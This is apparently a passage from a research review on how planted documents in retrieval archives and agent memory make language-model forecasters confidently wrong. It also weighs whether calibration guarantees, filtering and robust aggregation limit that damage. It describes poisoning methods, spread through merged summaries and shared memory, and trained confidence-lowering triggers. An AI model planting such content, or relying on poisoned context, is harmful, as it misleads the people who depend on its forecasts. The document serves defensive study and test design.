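Chance could explain the entire 20% reversal rate for stocks, since 17% of forecasts reversed between two clean runs (95% interval 11% to 23%). The 20% is therefore not good evidence that the damage spread beyond the targeted questions. The market questions are a clearer test, and fewer than 5% of those forecasts reversed.

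These figures come from targeted questions on which the attacker's article went unread. They are good evidence that unread text has no effect, but they don't show how often the article is retrieved for untargeted questions.

Zhang and Stadie set aside 24 stock questions about companies that none of the planted articles mentioned. These could have helped show whether the damage spreads, but their paper gives no results for them. The test would also have been easy to pass, since a search about one company is unlikely to return an invented story about another.

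### When other questions retrieve the same text

A forecaster might retrieve a false report that Tether's reserves are missing when asked whether Tether will become insolvent, but also when asked about the price of its coin, a regulator's next move or the wider cryptocurrency market. If the report were true, a good forecaster would revise all of those forecasts, so some effect on related questions is a normal result of using evidence.

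In their test on 37 stocks, Zhang and Stadie used a single article per company for both the 7-day and the 30-day forecast, so the test shows one article affecting two questions. However, both questions were targets, and they are very closely related.

This spread could help or hurt the attacker. If only the insolvency forecast changes, a user may notice that it contradicts the system's other forecasts about Tether. If those change too, the forecasts agree with each other, but more of them are wrong and someone is more likely to investigate.

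Genuine documents usually give unrelated questions some protection by outranking the planted ones. Nineteen of Zhang and Stadie's market questions asked whether a price would be above some level on a given date. The search found the planted article in only 5% of runs on these questions, because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked higher. When the researchers put the article in the context themselves, it still reversed 88% of opposing forecasts.

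*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested unrelated questions directly. The researchers had a system answer 100 ordinary questions before and after they added 100 documents planted for other questions. The paper reports only limited side effects, which fits the retrieval argument. But the sample is small. If the attack affected 1% of unrelated questions, a sample of this size would contain no affected questions more than a third of the time.

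Larger attacks can affect other questions much more. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 323 questions from NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark. They tested each question first with only its own five planted documents added to the collection, then with all 1,615. The table shows what one of their retrievers returned in its top ten results.

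| Documents in the collection | Questions that retrieved any planted document | Average planted documents in the top ten | Questions that retrieved a relevant genuine document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine only | 0% | 0 | 56% |
| Plus five planted for this question | 82% | 3.6 | 50% |
| Plus five planted for every question | 97% | 7.2 | 33% |

In the last row, only 80.5% of questions retrieved a document planted for them. Another 16% retrieved planted text that came entirely from attacks on other questions. The documents planted for other questions also pushed out more of the relevant genuine documents than a question's own five planted documents had.

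This test was extreme, since planted documents made up 31% of the collection and every question was a target, so there was no untargeted group. The retriever in the table used latent semantic analysis, an older method that matches documents by which words tend to occur together. Sung and colleagues measured only what the retriever returned, not the answers or confidence of a model that read it. Still, their results suggest that an attacker who targets many questions in one collection will find it harder to contain the damage.

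Systems that search widely may have the same problem on a smaller scale. The AIA Forecaster's agents find the article planted for a targeted question because they search widely, and this also makes them more likely to pick up such an article when answering an untargeted question.

### Summaries that mix sources

A system can also retrieve a planted claim without retrieving the planted document. LightRAG, which He's experiment on building regulations used, extracts facts from documents and combines those about the same thing, such as hot water, into one description, without recording which document supplied which part. The rules on water safety and energy use both mention hot water, so a claim planted for a question about one could be retrieved for a question about the other.

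In tests by He, planted claims reached the model through merged descriptions. In one test, a filter kept every planted passage out of the context, but 5 of 216 answers to targeted questions still gave the attacker's value instead of the right one. None of the 450 answers from the clean collection did so. For two such questions in a later batch, He recorded everything the model read, three times each. The false claim appeared in the merged descriptions all six times and never appeared in the passages.

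Those were all targeted questions, and the evidence on untargeted ones is inconclusive. In the main runs, which used the merged descriptions, accuracy fell 4 points because 13 of 150 results went from right to wrong and only 7 went from wrong to right. In the run without the descriptions, 4 of 75 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2.7 points. Accuracy in that run seemed to hold steady at about 94% because the figure left out questions the system declined to answer. Either loss could be due to chance, and the two are too similar to show that the descriptions made a difference.

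To keep the comparison clean, He's experiment put all questions that rest on the same regulation in the same half, targeted or untargeted. This left untargeted questions where damage was least likely, so the experiment shows little about untargeted questions closely related to the targeted ones.

### Shared conversations and memory

The retrieval argument assumes a separate context for each question, but people often ask several questions in one conversation. Suppose a purchasing assistant reads a false comment that one supplier's quote is in another currency, and gives a wrong answer because of it. Both the comment and the wrong answer are still in its context when the user asks about delivery times or next year's budget, and later answers may build on that wrong answer.

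Li and colleagues gave each task its own page. The two teams that attacked forecasters asked each question separately, and so did He. None of these results can show how far the damage would spread within a conversation. Tests with ordinary irrelevant documents suggest that a model copes well with them when it also has a passage containing the answer. A planted claim about the same supplier or company as the question may do more harm, because it is relevant.

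Memory extends the problem to later conversations, because many agents save notes or past messages and reread them when they start a new task. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a memory component in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. If a planted product preference enters the memory in the first exchange, it carries over to every later run that reads the memory. The paper also describes how one agent can pass planted content to another through the shared memory in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. Both cases come from analysing how the software works, not from real incidents.

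An agent's saved notes are often summaries, which can leave out where a claim came from. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for contaminated content that an agent summarises and later reuses. A purchasing assistant might read on a fake page that a supplier has lost its safety certificate and save only "certificate withdrawn". Taking down the page would not correct the note, and the assistant could no longer check who made the claim.

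Content in memory can also reach other users and other agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with synthetic users in which an agent searched a shared pool of memories and returned one user's entries to another. Giving each user a separate store prevented this. The test was about leaks of private information, but a planted claim could reach other users the same way. The survey also describes a feedback loop in which an agent repeats something from a user's stored profile and the user's reply then reinforces the entry.

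This work traces where planted content can go. The content's effect on calibration would depend on how often the agent reads its memory when answering later questions and whether the saved claim is relevant to them. An agent that loads its whole memory every time exposes every question to the claim, so the retriever no longer limits the damage. An agent that searches its memory for relevant notes keeps some of that protection.

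### Triggers and later training

A trained trigger, by contrast, is selective because the model has learned to distinguish questions that contain it from questions that don't. In Zeng and colleagues' attack, which made models less certain, the success rate for one model levelled off after about 1,000 training steps.

The attack can therefore fail if the model learns the trigger badly, and on Mistral-7B it worked less often with a new style of prompt or a new subject. A badly learned trigger might also affect questions that don't contain it. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on questions without the trigger. That comparison would miss a change in confidence that didn't change the answers, which is the effect they had trained the models to produce.

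Planted text needs no such training, but a developer might later collect it from the web and train a new model on it. The false claim could then influence the new model's answers even when the planted text isn't in the context. Zeng and colleagues designed their training to confine the effect to the attacker's questions, but nothing in ordinary training would do this. One page among billions might have no effect. If it did have an effect, telling the model to rely on its memory when sources conflict would no longer help, because its memory would contain the false claim.

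The attacks on forecasters and on He's system left the models' weights unchanged, so they offer no evidence about this risk.

### A correction that spreads the damage

An operator who tries to repair the damage can spread it to other questions. In He's attacked run, 62% of the answers with the top confidence rating were right. An operator who knew only this figure might treat every top rating as 62% confidence from then on.

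| Top-rated answers | Right | Gap if the top rating means 100% | Gap if it means 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions | 12% | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| Untargeted questions | 97% | +0.03 | −0.35 |
| All | 62% | +0.38 | 0 |

The correction makes the average look perfect, but the system is still badly overconfident on the targeted questions and is now underconfident on the rest, where its confidence ratings had stayed reliable despite the planted text. If it sends answers below 95% confidence to a person for review, that person now gets every untargeted answer, including the 97% that were right.

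### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure calibration on three groups of questions that share one attacked archive. Researchers would choose the groups before running anything. For an attack on the forecast of Tether's insolvency, they might look like this:

| Group | Example | Expected result if retrieval limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Will Tether become insolvent this year? | The gap rises where the system reads the planted articles |
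| Related | Will Tether's coin fall below 95 cents? | The gap changes only where the system reads them |
| Unrelated | Will it rain in Paris on Sunday? | No more change than between two clean runs |

The system would answer every question four times: twice with the clean archive, once with harmless articles added as a placebo, and once with the planted articles. For each answer, the researchers would record the confidence, the outcome and whether any planted claim had reached the context, including through a summary. They would report the gap and the ECE for each group.

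He's experiment already has part of this design, but it lacks related questions and separate clean ratings for the untargeted half.

Researchers should also vary the number of targeted questions, from one to several hundred, because Sung and colleagues' results suggest that larger attacks are harder to contain. They could then repeat the test with all the questions in one conversation, and again with an agent that keeps a memory. The retrieval argument would be wrong or incomplete if, on questions whose context contained no planted claim, the gap rose by more than it varies between clean runs.

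## What do calibration guarantees promise against an opponent?

Calibration guarantees ensure either that a forecaster has reason to report what it believes or that its confidence will match outcomes on average. They don't ensure that the text it bases its beliefs on is true, so an attacker can make it confidently wrong on a few chosen questions without violating these guarantees.

### What a proper scoring rule secures

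Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Under the Brier score, its loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The loss it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the report. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting its belief. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

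Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would do better to exaggerate.

The derivation takes the belief p as given, whatever its source. A forecaster who believed Lu and Zhang's false articles about Tether, and so thought insolvency was 95% likely, would get the best expected score by reporting 95%. The Brier score penalises that forecast only once the outcome is known.

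A different proper scoring rule would not solve this. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero under every other bounded proper rule. But all these rules score forecasts only against outcomes, so the evidence doesn't enter the score.

Foster and Hart also use a standard way to split the Brier score into two parts:

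Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Here calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast, and lower values are better. Models A and B from the first section were both perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.12 came entirely from refinement.

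### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues built a training reward from the Brier score. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is again q = p, which scores p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores at most 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores at most 0.09.

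Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were the Brier loss alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and incur no loss. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards permit this strategy. Doubling the weight on the Brier loss is enough to permit it, because a model with less than a 50% chance of being right then has a higher expected reward if it deliberately answers wrong. In their experiments, the strategy could appear on practical question sets under rewards that permit it, while rewards that rule it out were resistant to it.

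Damani and colleagues' result holds for the training distribution, the mix of questions and documents the model sees in training. The expected reward is an average over that mix, and p is how often an answer is right within it. If the documents are mostly truthful, a model may learn that an answer stated plainly in a passage is right 95% of the time, and stating 95% then earns the highest expected reward. When an attacker later plants a false passage that looks just like the true ones, the chance of being right drops, but nothing in the input would lead the model to state a lower number.

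In their training data, each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, but it got no practice with false evidence.

Even without an attacker, the model's calibration got worse when the questions changed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on six other question sets. The conventionally trained model averaged 0.46 on those six sets, so the reward still helped.

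A developer could include planted text in the training data. The model would then learn a level of confidence that fits how common planted text was in training, but an attacker can later make it more or less common.

### When a report may be planted

A short calculation shows how much that share matters. Suppose a company has a 15% chance of failing. If it is going to fail, a news report of missing funds appears with probability 0.5. If it isn't, such a report appears by mistake with probability 0.005. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure after a report is

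(0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.005) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose an attacker independently plants an identical report 20% of the time, regardless of whether the company will fail. The chance of seeing at least one report rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for a company that will fail, and to 1 − 0.995 × 0.8 = 0.204 for one that won't. The right answer after a report is now

(0.15 × 0.6) ÷ (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.204) ≈ 0.34

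The table shows the right answer at other planting rates.

| How often the attacker plants a report | Chance of failure, given a report |
|---|---|
| Never | 95% |
| 1% of the time | 86% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 21% |
| Always | 15% |

The forecaster reads the same words in every row, so even a careful reading of the report can't reveal the right confidence, which depends on a rate that the attacker chooses and can change at any time.

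Guessing this rate too high or too low worsens a forecaster's expected score. The next table gives expected Brier scores for three forecasters. The first assumes that every report is genuine and answers 95% after a report. The second assumes a 20% planting rate and answers 34% after one. Both answer 8% when there is no report, which is right at any planting rate below 100%. The third reads no news and always answers 15%.

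| Forecaster | No planting | 20% planting | Always planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every report | 0.073 | 0.211 | 0.762 |
| Assumes 20% planting | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Reads no news | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

At a 20% planting rate, the trusting forecaster does much worse than one who reads nothing. A forecaster who knows the rate is perfectly calibrated again and improves the score from 0.211 to 0.114, but does not recover the original 0.073. The remaining loss is in refinement, because the forecaster must give the same 34% forecast for genuine and planted reports. Even for a perfectly calibrated reader, the attack removes about three quarters of the benefit of reading the news.

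An attacker with particular targets would plant reports only for those companies. Suppose it targets 1% of companies, so that a report always appears for those and only genuine or mistaken reports appear for the rest. A forecaster who knows this rate but not the targets gives every company with a report an 86% chance of failing. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all reports. But only 15% of the targeted companies will fail, compared with 95% of the others with reports, so the forecasts are 71 points too high for the targeted companies and 9 points too low for the others.

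Economists have studied a similar problem. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank usually issues an official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which of the two it has read.

### A judge who is calibrated and still steered

A reader who knows exactly how a source chooses its evidence can stay calibrated, but the source may still steer the reader's decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

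The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the result truthfully. If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones.

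Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent then get a result that points to guilt. The judge correctly concludes that a defendant with this result has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts. The judge acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

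The judge's beliefs are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Of the defendants the judge thinks have a 50% chance of being guilty, half are, and of those the judge gives a 0% chance, none are. The prosecutor gains by adding innocent defendants to the first group until its chance of guilt falls to the threshold for conviction.

Calibration limits how often the prosecutor can get a conviction. The judge's average belief must equal the true rate of guilt, and here it does, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. A calibrated reader's belief can therefore reach a threshold t in at most (true rate ÷ t) of cases. If the judge convicted only at 95% or above, the prosecutor could get at most 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 32%, of defendants convicted.

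Lu and Zhang's forecasters had no such protection. Only 15% of the events happened, so a calibrated reader's forecasts would have averaged 15% under any attack, but false articles raised the average of their "calibrated" version to about 68%. Unlike the judge, who knows the prosecutor's strategy, the forecaster had no way to know the attacker's.

Planted text also differs from the prosecutor's evidence because the attacker can lie. If the prosecutor could report guilt for everyone, a judge who expected this would learn nothing from the report and acquit everyone, so lying would not help. A lie works when the reader cannot tell it from an honest report. In the planted-report example, the false reports are believable because most reports used to be genuine.

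The same kind of steering is possible when the strategic party makes the forecasts. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert whose forecasts must pass a calibration test against past outcomes. In their rain example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The expert can mix the two kinds of day into two groups, forecast 60% for one group and 40% for the other, and still pass, because it rains on 60% of days in the first group and 40% in the second. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would fail because the chance of rain is never above 80% or below 20%.

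The expert can use this freedom to influence decisions. Suppose an analyst earns commission whenever a client buys an asset, and the client buys if the forecast chance of a gain is at least 50%. If the analyst knows in advance which 30% of days will bring a gain, they could forecast 50% on those days and on an equal number of days without a gain. The client would then buy on 60% of days, just as the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

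Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities can get as high a payoff with calibrated forecasts as the prosecutor gets in the persuasion model, if the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough. The expert does not need to reveal or commit to a strategy, because passing the test makes the forecasts credible.

### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

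Online calibration, unlike the scoring rules and the persuasion model, does not assume probabilities that the reader knows or can learn. A forecaster repeatedly makes a prediction and then sees the outcome, and an opponent may choose the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad.

An opponent can defeat a predictable forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

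Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can escape this by randomising. On a given day it might say 45% or 55% with equal probability, and the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which. With the right randomisation, the forecasts come arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever weather the opponent chooses. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

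In Hart's proof, a rainmaker sets each day's chance of rain after seeing all past weather and forecasts. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could easily stay calibrated by announcing each day's chance of rain, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, applies because the game has a fixed length and each player has finitely many options. It implies that, since the forecaster has a good reply to each rainmaker strategy, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

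In the proof, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error, and chance variation adds at most another 1/(2N) on average after N³ forecasts. This guarantees an expected ECE of at most 10 points after 1,000 forecasts and at most 1 point after a million. The best known procedures improve on this rate only slightly, according to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026).

Planted text cannot break this guarantee, because the forecaster in Hart's game looks only at past weather and past forecasts. For the same reason, the forecaster cannot benefit from genuine news, so its forecasts may be as uninformative as Model A's. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a calibrated forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day when it rains every other day.

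A developer could try to keep the benefit of the news by correcting a language model's forecasts. Foster and Hart analyse a procedure that replaces each forecast with how often past events with the same forecast happened. If 34% of the events to which a model gave a 95% chance have happened, the procedure replaces the model's next 95% forecast with 34%. In the long run, this removes the calibration error and leaves only the refinement part of the Brier score.

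However, the correction comes too late for a sudden attack. Suppose 95 of the first 100 events that the model forecast at 95% happened. If an attacker then caused ten wrong forecasts in a row at that level, the procedure would still give 86% afterward. Like the correction to He's ratings, it would also make forecasts on untargeted questions worse.

### What the average can hide

Online calibration needs observed outcomes to correct its forecasts, and many uses of language models don't provide them. It may take months to find out whether a business becomes insolvent this year. A company may never find out that its purchasing assistant picked the more expensive supplier. Even when the outcome is known, a model with fixed weights does not learn from it unless the developer adds a procedure for doing so.

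The guarantee also covers only the average. With an ECE of 1 percentage point, 10,000 out of a million forecasts can still be almost completely wrong. A targeted attack can succeed even when the ECE is zero, because errors within a group of equally confident forecasts can offset each other. For example, if a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 95 are right, those answers are perfectly calibrated even if the five wrong ones are the five an attacker targeted.

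*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* calls calibration a weak guarantee on its own because it averages over the whole sequence. Multicalibration also guarantees calibration within chosen groups, but someone has to specify those groups.

A person who acts on calibrated forecasts will have almost no swap regret in the long run, an established result that Roth and Shi (2024) use in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*. Swap regret is how much better the person could have done by consistently replacing one action with another, such as sending every answer they accepted to a reviewer instead. Foster and Hart show that forecasts are calibrated in the long run if and only if acting on them leaves no such regret for every bounded set of gains and losses.

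A company can have no regret of this kind and still lose to an attacker. In the earlier example, 605 answers were above the 95% threshold, including five that had been attacked, and 23 of the 605 were wrong. Those errors cost $200 each, or $4,600 in total, while sending every answer to a reviewer at $10 each would have cost $6,050. The company was therefore right to accept the answers as a group, even though the attacker succeeded on all five targeted questions. Only a rule that singled out those five would have saved money, and the company didn't know which they were.

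### How much an opponent can gain in the long run

Calibration protects against one form of exploitation, in which a source publishes accurate reports until a reader trusts it, then switches to false ones and profits while that trust lasts. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang analysed whether a patient opponent can keep gaining this way from a reader whose forecasts are calibrated.

The starting point is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and makes the best reply. For instance, a security agency might commit to patrolling some sites more often than others, and an attacker who knows the pattern picks a target. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can gain when the follower replies this way.

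*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a repeated game in which the follower cannot see the leader's strategy. Each round, the follower forecasts that strategy from past rounds, plays its best reply to the forecast, and then learns what the leader did. If the forecasts are calibrated, the leader's long-run average gain cannot exceed the Stackelberg value, however the leader varies its behaviour. A leader who learns how the follower responds can reach that value.

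The limit holds because calibration keeps the follower's average forecast close to the leader's average behaviour across the rounds in which the follower takes any given action. That action is therefore close to the best reply to what the leader did in those rounds, so the leader cannot earn more than it would have by committing openly to that average behaviour.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the analysis to repeated persuasion where the sender cannot commit to a strategy. A receiver with almost no swap regret limits the sender to the value of the original persuasion problem. But a receiver who learns in a weaker way, by favouring whichever action has earned the most so far, can lose significantly more in some cases, because the sender can change strategy after building up a favourable record.

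These results limit the opponent's gain, but the limit can be high. In the prosecutor's case, it is a 60% conviction rate, and half of those convicted are innocent. The results assume that the reader gets feedback after each round on what the opponent did, or at least on how the reader's own decision turned out. A RAG system rarely gets feedback on which of its passages were planted.

The limit also applies to a long-run average, while an attacker may care about a single decision. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, one extra win in 1,000 rounds raises the average by only 0.001. A source that is honest 999 times and lies once, on the question that matters, can stay within the limit.

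### Why conformal guarantees fail

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single probability, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A developer might take 99 past questions with known answers, record the model's confidence in each right answer, and use the tenth-lowest value as a cutoff. For a new question, the set includes every answer in which the model's confidence is at or above the cutoff.

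The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. The model's confidence in the right answer to the new question is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it falls below the cutoff at most 10% of the time.

Planted text breaks this assumption when it appears with the new question but not with the 99 old ones. If the text lowers the model's confidence in the right answer below the cutoff, the set excludes that answer, and this can happen on every targeted question. Including attacked questions among the 99 would restore the guarantee only if future attacks were of the same kind and just as frequent. Even then, the 90% would be an average over all questions, and targeted questions could account for most of the failures.

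## Does filtering or combining sources limit manipulation?

Combining sources can limit manipulation as long as planted documents are a minority of what the system reads, and filtering can help keep them a minority. In tests on forecasters, both kinds of defence stopped most attacks that used a single false article. They gave less protection as the number of planted articles increased, and the strongest combination discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved.

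### One planted report among five

A system can treat each document as an expert. The model reads one document at a time and gives a probability based on that document alone, and a fixed rule combines these reports. Suppose four genuine documents each lead to a report of 0.2, and one planted document leads to a report of 0.999. The simple average is

(4 × 0.2 + 0.999) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.36

Another common rule averages log-odds. It converts each probability p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a probability. Each genuine report becomes −1.39 and the planted one 6.91. The five values average 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57. The median, the middle report when the five are sorted, is 0.2.

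The planted report cannot push the simple average above 0.36, because no probability exceeds 1. Averaging log-odds has no such limit, and would give 0.84 if the planted report were 0.999999. Giving extreme reports so much weight helps when they rest on strong evidence, but an attacker can make a report as extreme as they like.

The next table keeps the four genuine reports and adds more planted ones.

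| Planted reports of 0.999 | Average | Log-odds average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The median of the reports does not move while planted reports are a minority. Once they are a majority, the median is the attacker's figure, and a simple average would be safer.

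Taking the median also discards a lone report that is true. If the fifth document were accurate, the best forecast might be close to 0.999, but the median would still be 0.2.

### How many adversaries a rule can tolerate

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, work out which rule for combining experts' reports does best in the worst case. Each truthful expert receives a "high" or "low" signal about a yes-or-no question and reports it. These experts are equally accurate, though their signals may be correlated. Another k experts are adversaries who know the true answer, see the other reports and coordinate their own. The person combining the reports knows k but not which experts are adversaries.

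The rule counts "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, discards the k highest and k lowest reports, and averages the rest. With ten experts, two of them adversaries (k = 2), and seven reports of "high", the average is (7 − 2) ÷ (10 − 4), or 83%.

Guo and Kong measure a rule's loss as the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome. They define the rule's regret as this loss minus the loss of someone who sees only the truthful reports and knows how the signals are related. They prove that discarding the k lowest and k highest reports gives the smallest worst-case regret, as long as adversaries make up less than a certain share of the experts.

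The bound depends on how likely the event is and how accurate the truthful experts are. If the event has a 50% chance and each truthful expert is right with probability q, their formula simplifies to

largest tolerable share = (2q − 1) ÷ 2q

The rule can therefore tolerate 44% adversaries when truthful experts are right 90% of the time, 37.5% when they are right 80% of the time, and 17% when they are right 60% of the time. Above the bound, the best rule ignores the experts. With 80% accuracy, the worst-case regret is 0.20 without adversaries, 0.27 when they make up a fifth of the experts, and 0.50 at the bound, the same as always answering 50%.

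Under squared error, the loss behind the Brier score, the best rule also limits how confident the combined forecast can be. If truthful experts are right 80% of the time and a fifth of all experts are adversaries, the rule never gives a forecast above 73% or below 27%, even when every expert agrees. Using the rule requires knowing how accurate the truthful experts are. Guo and Kong show that without this knowledge, the best worst-case forecast is the event's general frequency.

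These results assume that experts report only "high" or "low". If they report probabilities and some may know much more than others, a single adversary can make the reports useless. Suppose one expert knows the answer and reports 100%, the others know nothing and report 50%, and an adversary reports 0%. If the opposite answer were true, the informed expert would report 0% and the adversary 100%. The list of reports would look the same, so the best worst-case forecast is 50%. Documents can differ this much too, since one may contain the decisive fact while the others only cover the same topic.

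A rule that limits worst-case loss need not produce calibrated forecasts. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, construct a calibrated combined expert, but they assume that every expert they combine is already calibrated. In an example adapted from theirs, patients fall into three equally common groups, A, B and C. One expert gives a 30% chance of disease for anyone in A or B, and another gives 10% for A. If both are calibrated, the chance for B must be 50%, because A and B average 30%. Suppose instead that planted text made the second expert give 10% for A when the true figure was 50%. The error would carry over to B, because the same arithmetic would still give 50% when the true figure was 10%.

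### Experts who collude for a sure gain

Adversaries lie to mislead the person combining the reports, but paid experts may also misreport just to earn more. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single expert earns less on average by reporting anything but their true belief. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) proves that groups can still gain by misreporting. When each expert is paid separately under any strictly proper rule, experts who disagree about a yes-or-no event can coordinate their reports and earn more in total whether or not the event occurs.

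*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. An expert who reports a probability p of rain receives 1 − (1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − p² if it doesn't.

| Reports | Total reward if it rains | Total reward if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
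| 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

If the experts all report their average, together they gain 0.14 whichever outcome occurs, and they can divide the gain so that each benefits. The gain equals the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3², so it grows with their disagreement. They would also be guaranteed a gain if they all reported the same number anywhere between 54.6% and 63.7%.

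The proof for other rules uses G(p), the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. G curves upwards under every strictly proper rule. The group picks the shared report at which the slope of G equals the average of its slopes at the members' beliefs. Because G curves upwards, the group's gain is positive, and it is the same whether or not the event happens.

The person paying for the forecasts loses money and never learns that the experts disagreed, because all three reported 60% even though one was nearly certain of rain.

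Neyman and Roughgarden remove the sure gain by making each payment depend on the other experts' reports. With m experts, expert i receives

score of i's report − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × probability the others' average gave to the actual outcome

where the score is the quadratic rule, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and α is a constant that is either negative or sufficiently large. An expert acting alone should still be honest, because the added terms depend only on what the others report. A coalition's total reward now depends only on the average of its members' reports. In the rain example, three reports of 60% have the same average as the honest reports, so they earn exactly the same total. If the coalition moves its average, it gains under one outcome and loses under the other.

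A coalition may still find a change that all its members expect to profit from, even though they might lose. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes preventing this by pairing experts at random and paying each the difference between their score and their partner's. The two payments always sum to zero, so the pair cannot gain by colluding. But the proof does not cover colluders who land in different pairs. In that case, two experts who believe 40% and 60% but both report 50% would together gain whatever the outcome. If they were paired with each other, they would lose nothing overall.

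### Where the analogy with experts breaks down

The people who write documents aren't rewarded for accuracy, so no contract can make them honest. An attacker who plants a false report wants to move the forecast and doesn't care how the report scores. The work on collusion is relevant where a system rewards the people or programs that supply its forecasts. For documents, it mainly shows that identical reports don't necessarily reflect independent judgements.

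The theory of adversarial experts fits better, because it allows adversaries to report anything. But its bounds assume a limit on the adversaries' share of the experts. If a system counts each document as an expert, an attacker can raise that share by publishing more documents. Genuine documents may not be independent either, as when ten newspapers reprint one agency report.

Zhang and Stadie suggest that a system require several independent sources for a claim and count near-copies as one source. This would also exclude true stories that only one outlet has reported, and they did not measure how much genuine news would be lost.

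### A separate forecast for each document

Lu and Zhang tested the expert approach on their basic forecaster. The model made one forecast from each article it kept and one without any article, and the system reported the median. The table shows the effect of false articles supporting "yes".

| False articles | Average rise, undefended | Average rise, with median | Reversal rate, undefended | Reversal rate, with median |
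|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 3 points | 56% | 18% |
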